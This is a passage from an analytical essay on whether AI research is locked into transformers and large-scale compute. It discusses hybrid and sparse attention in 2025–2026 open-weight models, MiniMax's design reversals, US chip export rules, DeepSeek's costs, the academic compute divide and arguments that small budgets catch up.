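Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements delivered their full benefit only at large scale. This is consistent with the necessity explanation, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another: researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they were increasing compute at the time. If budgets had stayed at 10^18 FLOP since 2012, the same people might have found improvements that work best at 10^18. We can't distinguish these explanations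 from the historical record, because budgets grew throughout the period.

Growing budgets may also help the field abandon a poor architecture. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin that was hard to miss. At small scale, a well-tuned older method can hide a new method's advantage. This is a good argument against permanent lock-in to an inferior design, but it applies only to methods whose advantage grows with compute. A method that does best in small runs becomes less attractive to frontier laboratories as budgets grow.

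### Methods that have had less work

The hardest problem with equal-compute tests is that researchers may have spent much more time improving one method than the other. Suppose two methods began with equal potential, and researchers then spent ten years on one of them and made it eight times as efficient. If half of that gain, measured in logarithms, also carries over to the neglected method, that method is now 2.8 times as efficient as before. It will still need 2.8 times as much compute to match its rival in a fair test, and observers will conclude that it is worse.

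Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this about their own LSTM. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent many years learning how to scale transformers, and they think finding the best settings for another architecture might take similar effort. A small team can't do that much work as part of a single experiment.

How much this matters depends on how much of the accumulated work a rival can use. A September 2026 experiment, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, gives some indication. The researchers trained models on different combinations of model designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements to model design gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 on fairly easy test questions, while improvements to the data gave 12. The two gains were mostly independent, so an old design benefited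 from new data about as much as a new one did.

Better data should help a recurrent network too. If most progress comes from data, a rival architecture would start with much of that benefit, and lock-in to the transformer would be weak. Olmo Hybrid is consistent with this, since it used Olmo 3's data and most of its training recipe and did well at the first large-scale attempt. But the data experiment tested only transformers, and the researchers warn that better data may matter less for larger models. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests at this scale can't measure. A new architecture might have to solve some of the problems of large-scale training again.

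Unequal maturity is a much larger problem for alternatives to backpropagation. None of these experiments tested such an alternative at any scale. It could use the same data, but much less of the other accumulated work would carry over, so a poor result might reflect either the method or the lack of work on it.

Repeated tests would be more informative than single ones. If a neglected method with only a dozen people working on it needed ten times as much compute as the standard one in one year, five times as much the next and 2.5 times as much the year after, that would be a good reason to invest more in it, even though it lost every comparison. If it still needed ten times as much after several years of well-funded work, immaturity would be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

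## Design changes in released frontier models

On 5 March the Allen Institute announced its 7-billion-weight hybrid in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). By then two Chinese companies had released much larger hybrids, one with 397 billion weights and the other with about a trillion. Both are open-weight models, which means the developer publishes the trained network and anyone can examine its design. These releases are the best public record of how quickly developers change a design once they have a reason to.

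### What changed inside the models

A dense model uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses about 104 billion on each token. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, a dense model of the same size would need about 27 times as much compute to train on the same text.

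Developers were still debating the move to mixture of experts in early 2025, but *Qwen3.5*, a Hugging Face community article from February 2026, calls the question settled. Later releases support that. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight designs, has 23 entries dated October or November 2026, and all of those with more than 33 billion weights use mixture of experts.

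Most other changes concern attention, which takes a lot of compute and memory on long texts, partly because each attention layer stores an entry for every token it has processed. A sliding-window layer avoids much of this by attending only to a fixed number of recent tokens, such as the last 4,096. With sparse attention, a layer can attend to any earlier part of the text, but a small scoring network first picks the tokens most likely to matter. If it picks 2,048 from a text of a million tokens, the layer attends to about 0.2 percent of the text, although the scoring network still has to score the rest.

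Linear-attention and Mamba layers keep a running memory of fixed size instead. In Gated DeltaNet, one learned gate controls how fast old content fades and another controls how strongly each new token changes the memory. Developers keep some attention layers for exact recall, but memory use still falls a lot. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, stores about 93 gigabytes of entries for a million-token text. GLM-5.3-Flash stores about 12, mainly because only 11 of its layers keep them, compared with 78 in GLM-5.2.

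### From side project to flagship

In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, recalls that in December 2023 the Mamba and Striped Hyena designs led many researchers to ask whether models needed full attention. Those early models faded, partly because they were awkward to implement and train and did less well at larger sizes.

The second attempt moved faster. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025 as an alternative to its main Qwen3 models. Five months later, it used the same pattern of three linear layers for each attention layer in its flagship Qwen3.5 (Raschka, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). Moonshot tried its own version in Kimi Linear in autumn 2025. Kimi K3 is essentially Kimi Linear made nearly 60 times larger (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

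| Model | Released | Linear or Mamba layers | Attention layers | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 36 | 12 | 80 billion |
| Kimi Linear | Autumn 2025 | 20 | 7 | 48 billion |
| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | February 2026 | 70 | 10 | 1 trillion |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 45 | 15 | 397 billion |
| Olmo Hybrid | March 2026 | Three quarters | One quarter | 7 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | March 2026 | 40 | 8 | 120 billion |
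| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | 48 | 12 | 550 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 | 24 | 2.8 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 | 11, all sparse | 320 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 | 24, all sparse | 2.8 trillion |

Developers also adopted each other's designs. Ant Group used a linear attention layer called Lightning Attention in Ling 2.5, then replaced it with Moonshot's in Ling 3.0 Flash in August 2026. The Korean company Upstage adopted Moonshot's layer in July. Z.ai also used it in GLM-5.3-Flash, which the company calls the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention (*GLM-5.3-Flash*).

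Developers moved in different directions. Z.ai's much larger GLM-5.4, dated November, uses sparse attention and no linear layers. IBM put Mamba layers in Granite 4 models, but its Granite 4.1 30B, from April 2026, has ordinary attention in all 64 layers. Developers also disagree about the best replacement for ordinary attention. Lambert reports that hybrids with Mamba-2 layers did worse than a plain transformer in the Allen Institute's scaling tests, but NVIDIA builds its Nemotron models around Mamba-2.

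Company figures don't show which choice is best. Ant Group reports that Ling 2.5 produces text 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, an older model of similar total size, on texts of 32,000 tokens. As Raschka points out, the figure compares two complete systems, so the layer mix may explain only part of the difference.

Among the gallery's 23 entries for October and November 2026, nine mix sliding windows with full attention, six use sparse or compressed attention without linear layers, five include linear or Mamba layers, and one combines short convolutions with attention. Only two use full attention in every layer, and neither has more than 33 billion weights. The count treats a small company's model the same as a flagship, and several entries are updates of earlier models, but new open-weight designs now clearly seldom use full attention in every layer.

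### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax had adopted linear attention early. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined mostly Lightning Attention layers with some full attention. In October 2025 it released M2, a 230-billion-weight model with full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

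Sun's main reason was quality. On the standard tests of the time, the earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts to reach an answer. The team devised a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But they didn't know whether the test would predict performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

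Finding out would have been expensive because, Sun writes, harder tasks need far more experimental compute before a difference between two designs becomes statistically clear. While training M1, a later linear-attention model, with reinforcement learning, the team also ran into serious numerical problems that smaller experiments had not revealed. A developer that keeps full attention can skip much of this checking, since years of use have already exposed that design's weaknesses. This advantage does not depend on software or chips, and it would remain even if a rival design were equally good.

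MiniMax also tested sliding-window attention for M2, and Raschka summarises the results in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the full-attention and sliding-window versions both scored 99 on two retrieval tests. At 128,000 tokens, on a test of picking out the most common words, the full-attention version scored 90 and the sliding-window version 72. Results on other tasks were mixed, and the sliding-window version did better on two evaluations of agents.

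This comparison put the newer design at a greater disadvantage than it seems to. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, describes changing the attention in existing models and then training them further, on up to trillions of tokens. Sun's explanation for the failure is that a model learns early in training how to find distant information, and later training can hardly change how it does this. The experiment is therefore better evidence about converting a trained model than about using sliding windows from the start. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a different result in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once each layer could learn to give little or no attention to any token. Sun had denied that the lack of this ability caused MiniMax's problem.

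The other reasons were about tools. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, which developers use to save memory and time. Serving software also lacked good support for prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text, and for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Sun wrote that linear attention in theory needs less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but only software that can take advantage of this will achieve the saving. Sun thought all three problems looked solvable.

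Sun predicted that attention methods that use less compute would gradually show their benefits as texts grew longer and the growth of computing power slowed. Many readers still took the post as proof that these methods had failed. tscholak (2025), a researcher whose team was building hybrids, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not claimed this.

MiniMax changed course again eight months later. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and its October successor uses it in all 60. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a test model with 109 billion weights, sparse attention performed on par with ordinary attention while needing 28.4 times less attention compute per token on million-token texts. Unlike the design that disappointed MiniMax, sparse attention can still look up any earlier token exactly.

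According to Sun, MiniMax made its decision based on quality, and the tools made that decision easier. This fits the preference explanation better than lock-in. MiniMax left full attention, returned to it and left again within about two years, which a company trapped by its past investment could hardly have done. However, its caution about hidden weaknesses slowed it down, and the companies that scaled up linear attention in the meantime seem not to have had the same trouble.

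### How long the tools took

The Allen Institute ran into the software problem with Olmo Hybrid. Lambert reports that post-training, the training stages after pretraining, went less smoothly than pretraining. With Olmo 3's post-training recipe, the hybrid did better on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Lambert's best guess is that the hybrid needed different training examples, because the team had developed its recipe on transformers.

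Lambert calls open-source support for new architectures "horrific". To get stable results from vLLM, a popular program for running language models, the team had to turn off two of its speed optimisations and store the hybrid's running memory at higher precision. This slowed generation so much that reinforcement learning took more compute for the hybrid than for Olmo 3, although the hybrid's smaller memory needs should have reduced the compute required. A group that looked only at total compute could have rejected the better design. Lambert expected a fix to take three to six months.

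Less than five months later, vLLM supported Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains how the developers handled prefix caching. An attention layer keeps a separate entry for each token, so the program can reuse the entries for any beginning that prompts share. A linear layer overwrites its memory at every token, so the program has to save a copy at the right moment, and one layer's copy takes as much space as attention entries for a few thousand tokens. vLLM therefore saves copies at the ends of prompts, at regular intervals, and wherever the same beginning appears a second time. Speculative decoding also worked, raising single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Prefix caching and speculative decoding are two of the three gaps on Sun's list, and vLLM's developers say the new caching helps every similar hybrid. SGLang's *Kimi K3* describes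 release-day support in a second serving program.

Moonshot did part of this work itself by publishing fast code for its linear layers, which vLLM's team and an independent programmer then improved. It acted much like the sponsor that Liebowitz and Margolis described, although it can't charge the other companies that benefit. After that, increasing returns also favoured hybrids, since the next developer could start with better software. But increasing returns can't explain the hybrids released within weeks of K3, because their developers must have chosen the design months earlier, while the tools were still poor. Poor tools delayed hybrids and made them more expensive, but didn't stop well-funded companies from building them.

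### Where the savings went

More efficient attention did not make frontier models less compute-intensive. Kimi K2 used about 32 billion weights per token and K3 uses 104 billion, so Moonshot more than tripled this part of the compute in the same release that made attention more efficient. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that open-weight developers had kept improving post-training but had barely increased model size, and that they needed to do both. Some developers instead reduced the number of weights used per token. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion, compared with 22 billion in the largest open Qwen3 model.

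Part of the saving went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and gradient descent makes successful behaviour more likely. The model generates huge numbers of long attempts, so cheaper generation allows more training for the same money. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer writes that Moonshot used the compute it saved on attention and through faster code to run training in 51 million small virtual machines. Alibaba also reports large-scale reinforcement learning for Qwen3.5.

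Reasoning models use more compute per answer. If a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning where it once wrote a 500-token answer, it generates 100 times as many tokens, and halving the compute per token still leaves the answer using 50 times as much compute. Some developers are trying to limit this increase. In September 2026, for example, the company Fireworks released a version of K3 that it had trained to reason more briefly.

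A few new designs use more compute per token. Nanbeige 4.2, a small model from July 2026, runs the same 22 layers twice, which doubles the computation in those layers without adding weights (Raschka, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*). GLM-5.4 repeats 28 of its 78 layers, so each token passes through 106 layers.

Diffusion is a larger change in how a model produces text. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, while a diffusion model starts with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and fills in many at once, usually over several rounds of correction. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* listed it among the alternatives in November 2025, when the largest and most capable open-weight models still wrote token by token. By July 2026, K3 used diffusion for the drafting step of speculative decoding. A small diffusion model proposes a block of tokens in one pass, and K3 then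 checks the block. K3 accepts about 4.7 tokens per step on code and 2.6 on creative writing, where the next word is harder to guess. Like a hybrid, a diffusion model learns by gradient descent and runs on GPUs, so even a complete switch to diffusion would leave most of the compute-intensive approach unchanged.

### What the switches say about lock-in

Released models are strong evidence that developers are not locked into the original transformer. Alibaba moved hybrid architectures from a side project to its flagship in five months, and Moonshot did so in less than a year. Qwen3.5 came out only a little over two years after the excitement about Mamba. Throughout these changes, developers kept using gradient descent, large-scale training and GPUs.

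The releases don't establish that the field is stuck on those three. Developers moved away from full attention when they had an alternative that worked about as well and cost less. Nobody has offered them a comparable alternative to gradient descent, so we don't know how they would respond to one. They would have kept gradient descent whether it was the best method available or they were locked into it.

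Hybrids were also an easy change to make. A developer can replace three quarters of a transformer's layers and keep the training data, most of the software and the rest of the network, much as speech researchers once replaced a single part of their recognisers. A developer who switched to a new learning rule could keep much less. Developers have been cautious even about changes to architecture. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count of the gallery's 101 entries in early September 2026, lists only one model without attention, the 7-billion-weight xLSTM. Another 21 combine attention with linear or Mamba layers, and 27 use sliding windows, which need fewer changes to existing software. If poor tools were a decisive barrier, we would expect far fewer hybrids than sliding-window models.

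The new attention designs suggest that chips are harder to change than models. MiniMax and its co-authors, some from NVIDIA, designed their sparse attention to select whole blocks of tokens because GPUs handle blocks efficiently. In David's history of the keyboard, typewriter makers likewise adapted their machines to the typists because retraining typists cost more than changing the machines.

Closed laboratories don't publish their designs, so nearly all of this evidence comes from companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March 2026, Lambert guessed there was about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models was a hybrid. The missing data could bias the evidence in either direction. Sun writes that nobody with unlimited compute would bother with attention that uses less of it, which suggests that the richest laboratories need such methods less. But they also serve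 the most users, so they would gain the most from a small saving per token.

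## What researchers do when compute is scarce

Universities and Chinese companies need methods that use less compute, though the richest laboratories may have little need for them. Most universities cannot afford a frontier training run, and since 2022 US export rules have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy.

Economists call an outside event a natural experiment when it cuts one group's resources but not a similar group's, because it divides the groups roughly as an experimenter would. Researchers who lose compute might turn to different methods, reduce the compute their usual methods need, or fall behind. Every laboratory wants lower costs, so a cheaper model from a Chinese company is evidence about scarcity only if companies with plenty of chips did not make similar savings over the same period.

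### Export rules that kept changing

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market. It calculates about as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data more slowly. New rules in October 2023 covered the H800 too. In April 2025 the US government required licences for a weaker chip, the H20. It relented that summer, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200.

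Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against this with a new rule. The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for five more countries.

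The export rules are an imperfect experiment because how much compute a Chinese company lost depended on the year, what it had bought earlier and what it could rent abroad. Money also affects how much compute a company can use. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and some of that gap would exist without any export rules.

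### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, became the standard example of doing more with less compute. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which uses a claim about V3's cost as a test case for AI fact-checking, quotes the company's figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for the full training. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost about another $294,000.

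Meta used about 30.8 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the same year, which is 11 times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek-V3 took. But Llama also uses 11 times as many weights on each token (405 billion, compared with 37 billion for V3), and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's weights on each token, therefore accounts for most of the difference. Laboratories with plenty of chips were adopting that design too.

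DeepSeek used more training compute for its next major model after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model, describes a network with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of which are used on each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per token for each weight used, that comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the figure for V3. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes from DeepSeek's work that the high training costs of earlier models "were not technically necessary". That may be right about the models V3 matched, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have stayed near the frontier without raising its own compute.

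The V4 model is still a transformer. Its main new feature is attention that compresses the stored entries for earlier tokens. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the compute per token and 10 percent of the memory that DeepSeek's previous model needed. DeepSeek also trained most of the weights with Muon, a newer version of gradient descent, instead of AdamW. The company calls the design bold but says it kept many components it had already validated, to limit the risk. A laboratory with enough compute for only one large run has more reason to be cautious than one with enough for five, so scarcity may discourage the experiments that a real change of method would need.

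The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability and a similar price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. These figures use list prices, which may not match the cost of running the models. Still, OpenAI had far more compute and produced a model of about the same ability at a broadly similar price, so scarce compute can't be the only reason that Chinese models are cheap to run.

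### Different chips, similar models

Export rules seem to have had their largest effect on hardware. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-weight model that it said it had trained on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion weights per token and was trained on some 35 trillion tokens, which implies about 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham estimates that the cluster could do that in about 33 days.

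Meituan's engineers adapted the model to the chips. They used sparse attention and added a block of 135 billion weights that stores common token patterns, so the model can look them up instead of calculating them. They also divided the training work among the chips in six different ways. The finished model performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Nvidia's GB300 delivers an estimated eight to ten times the training throughput of a recent Huawei chip, so Meituan needed more chips and engineering time to avoid relying on Nvidia.

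It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used Huawei chips, while Gizchina (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed its training hardware. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek could have done much of the post-training on Huawei chips but finds no proof that it used them for pretraining. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, pressure to use Chinese chips probably led to a failed training run that delayed the model by months.

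These companies changed chip supplier, at considerable cost, before they changed the kind of model they trained. This is some evidence against lock-in to Nvidia, but weaker evidence against hardware lock-in in general, because Huawei's chips are also parallel processors built for the matrix multiplication that transformers need.

### How far Chinese models trail

According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind on reasoning. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of them non-public. The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that models with downloadable weights, many of them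 Chinese, trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

Chinese laboratories would lag by about this much if they used the same methods with less compute. Suppose frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as productive each year, so that effective compute grows 14-fold a year. A laboratory with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would then be about ten months behind.

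The result is sensitive to the assumed gap in compute. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 needed about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, assuming Moonshot used as much text as Meituan. That is about a thirty-ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and implies a lag of 17 months. Yet *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released a month earlier, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, but K3 still seems to have done better than its compute would suggest.

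Several things besides better methods could explain that. Some companies obtained more compute than the rules intended. ChinaTalk says that other Chinese laboratories relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented abroad. In 2024, US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, as part of a wider inquiry into chips diverted to China. Some companies also had stockpiles of chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first rules took effect.

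Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs, is harder to account for. It makes catching up cheaper, so it hides some of the effect of scarcity. It also encourages followers to use the leaders' methods, because a company can distil GPT into another language model much more easily than into a different kind of system. US companies are now trying to stop the practice. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists this crackdown alongside export controls as a reason the gap could widen to nine months.

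Chinese laboratories have many skilled researchers and relatively few chips, so their response to scarcity should be informative. They made the standard method more efficient and fell somewhat behind. Unfortunately, both outcomes are consistent with all three explanations. The shortage was also fairly mild. At fivefold growth a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute has what the frontier had 17 months earlier, when the leading laboratories were already training large transformers. Even researchers with no attachment to the transformer would therefore have had little reason to abandon it.

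### What universities work on instead

Universities face a much larger shortage. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team, a protein model, used less than 1 percent as much compute as industry's largest, even though the team had access to a national laboratory's supercomputers.

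The gap is smaller in everyday research. Among 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30 percent of industry teams had better hardware than any academic team. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to money and partly to staff, because a large cluster needs specialist engineers and a PhD project may have only one or two people.

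Many academics have responded to scarce compute by working on topics that need less of it. Across 25 subfields with about 1.2 million papers, a 10 percent rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.8 percent. Other academics study models that companies have already trained. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

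The second response works against diversity. An academic who can't train a large model but can download one will naturally study the design that companies chose, and will produce tools and findings that make that design more useful to the next person. Besiroglu and colleagues warn that a released model can set architectural standards that pre-empt competing ones. In Arthur's terms, scarcity adds adopters to the leading technology. Free models give researchers without compute a good reason not to develop alternatives, though some still do.

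These figures stop in 2022 and describe a correlation. Academics may have left compute-heavy subfields because they could no longer compete, or companies may have hired more people and published more there. Researchers also choose where to work, and those who badly want to train large models can take a job at a company. *The De-democratization of AI* gets closer to a natural experiment by treating the success of deep learning in 2012 as a surprise. In 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, large firms and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their share of AI research afterwards, while the share of other universities fell. Lower-ranked universities also have less money for salaries, so the need for compute may not be the only cause, although an analysis of the papers' text pointed to it.

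Governments have begun to provide compute through the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain. Besiroglu and colleagues want such programmes to favour work that companies neglect, including risky projects that might lead to new paradigms. Programmes that let academics choose their own topics would be more useful as an experiment. If academics who received thousands of chips mostly trained transformers, that would suggest they work on their current topics only because they lack compute. Scaling up something unusual instead would suggest that a lack of compute had been holding back the alternatives.

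### Very small models that reason by repetition

Some researchers aim for low compute from the start. The best-known recent example is the Tiny Recursive Model, built at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the model, which has 7 million weights in two layers. A large model passes its input through many different layers, but this one applies the same two layers repeatedly, which allows many steps of calculation with few weights. It keeps a low-level and a high-level internal state. In each cycle, it updates the low-level state several times, using the puzzle it is solving and the high-level state, and then updates the high-level state once. After enough cycles, it reads the answer from the high-level state.

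The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The tiny model scored 45 percent on the first version of the test and 8 percent on the harder second version. It did better than most language models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01 percent of their weights. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million weights and scored 40 percent on the first version. Training the tiny model for ARC-AGI takes about three days on four H100s, which costs roughly $600 at $2 per GPU-hour.

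The comparison is uneven because a language model can do thousands of other things, while the tiny model learns only grid puzzles. Researchers even train it separately for sudoku, mazes and ARC. The tiny model's lead also didn't last. When CAISI tested models in April 2026 on a non-public part of the second ARC test, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 46 percent. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the tiny model's 8 percent, but the gap is too wide for the difference in puzzles to matter much.

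Recursive models are still the clearest case in this section of researchers moving away from reliance on scale, but they keep most other standard methods. The repeated network consists of transformer blocks and learns by backpropagation on GPUs, which makes it easy for other researchers to build on the idea. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) changes the repeated block to a hybrid one, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) continues the same line of work. Training costs a few hundred dollars, the software already exists and the test is public, so almost nothing stops researchers from trying the idea. If it is still confined to puzzles after several years of such work, switching costs would be a poor explanation for its limited use.

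### The argument that small budgets catch up

If returns to scale diminish, scarcity might matter less over time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves 1.4-fold a year, and from better algorithms, which improve 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold. Both follow the scaling law

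L(C) = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

where $1,000 initially buys 10^20 FLOP. The formula gives these errors above the floor of 1.7:

| Year | Frontier spending | Small developer's error | Frontier error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer keeps increasing its spending. By then the frontier developer has so little error left to remove that extra compute barely helps, while the small developer is still improving. With an older estimate of how quickly error falls, the peak comes after about ten years.

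Gundlach and colleagues checked this against real models and got mixed results. On one broad knowledge test, models sold at a fixed low price per token were catching up with the best models. But the gap seemed constant or growing when they compared models by number of weights instead. They also doubted that the argument would hold for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model go beyond imitating human text.

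*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that the gap eventually closes on any score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

The length of task a model can complete is one such measure. Suppose every step of a task must succeed, and each step fails with a small probability ε. The longest task the model completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving ε doubles the length. In the table, the small developer's error is 2.7 times the frontier's in year 5 and about 7 times in year 10. If ε is proportional to that error, the frontier model can complete tasks longer by the same factors, even though the difference between the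 two errors halves over that period.

### Has the gap closed in 2026?

Both patterns appear in comparisons between China and the United States. Chinese laboratories have much less compute, though they are not a strict test of the argument because their budgets are growing. The performance gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, when it fell to 6 percent, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. The gap does not show a similar fall when measured in months.

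CAISI's results show the same contrast within one set of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 44 percent against 78 on a programming test where neither model was near the maximum. CAISI's overall scale has no maximum, and GPT-5.5 leads by 460 points on it, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high as V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

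Models trained on small compute budgets keep improving. V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek V4, uses 13 billion weights per token and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, less than V3 needed 16 months earlier. Even so, its base model beat the base model of V3's successor on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. Someone who needs only the capabilities that the best models had a year or two ago can get them with much less compute.

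But the frontier has not slowed enough for the others to catch up. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also has no fixed ceiling, has risen faster since laboratories turned to reasoning models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had doubts about the kind of training these models use. In Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models since January 2026, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

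The argument also assumes that better algorithms help small and large developers equally. All three people who made it later helped produce evidence against this assumption, in the experiments on LSTMs and transformers. The estimated progress there was 20-fold over 11 years at 10^16 FLOP, or about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. A budget of $1,000 buys far more than 10^16 FLOP, so the right figure for the small developer is probably between the two. At 1.3-fold, the small developer's error above the floor would take about seven years to halve, compared with a little over three in the original calculation.

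## Investment, chips and software as barriers to switching

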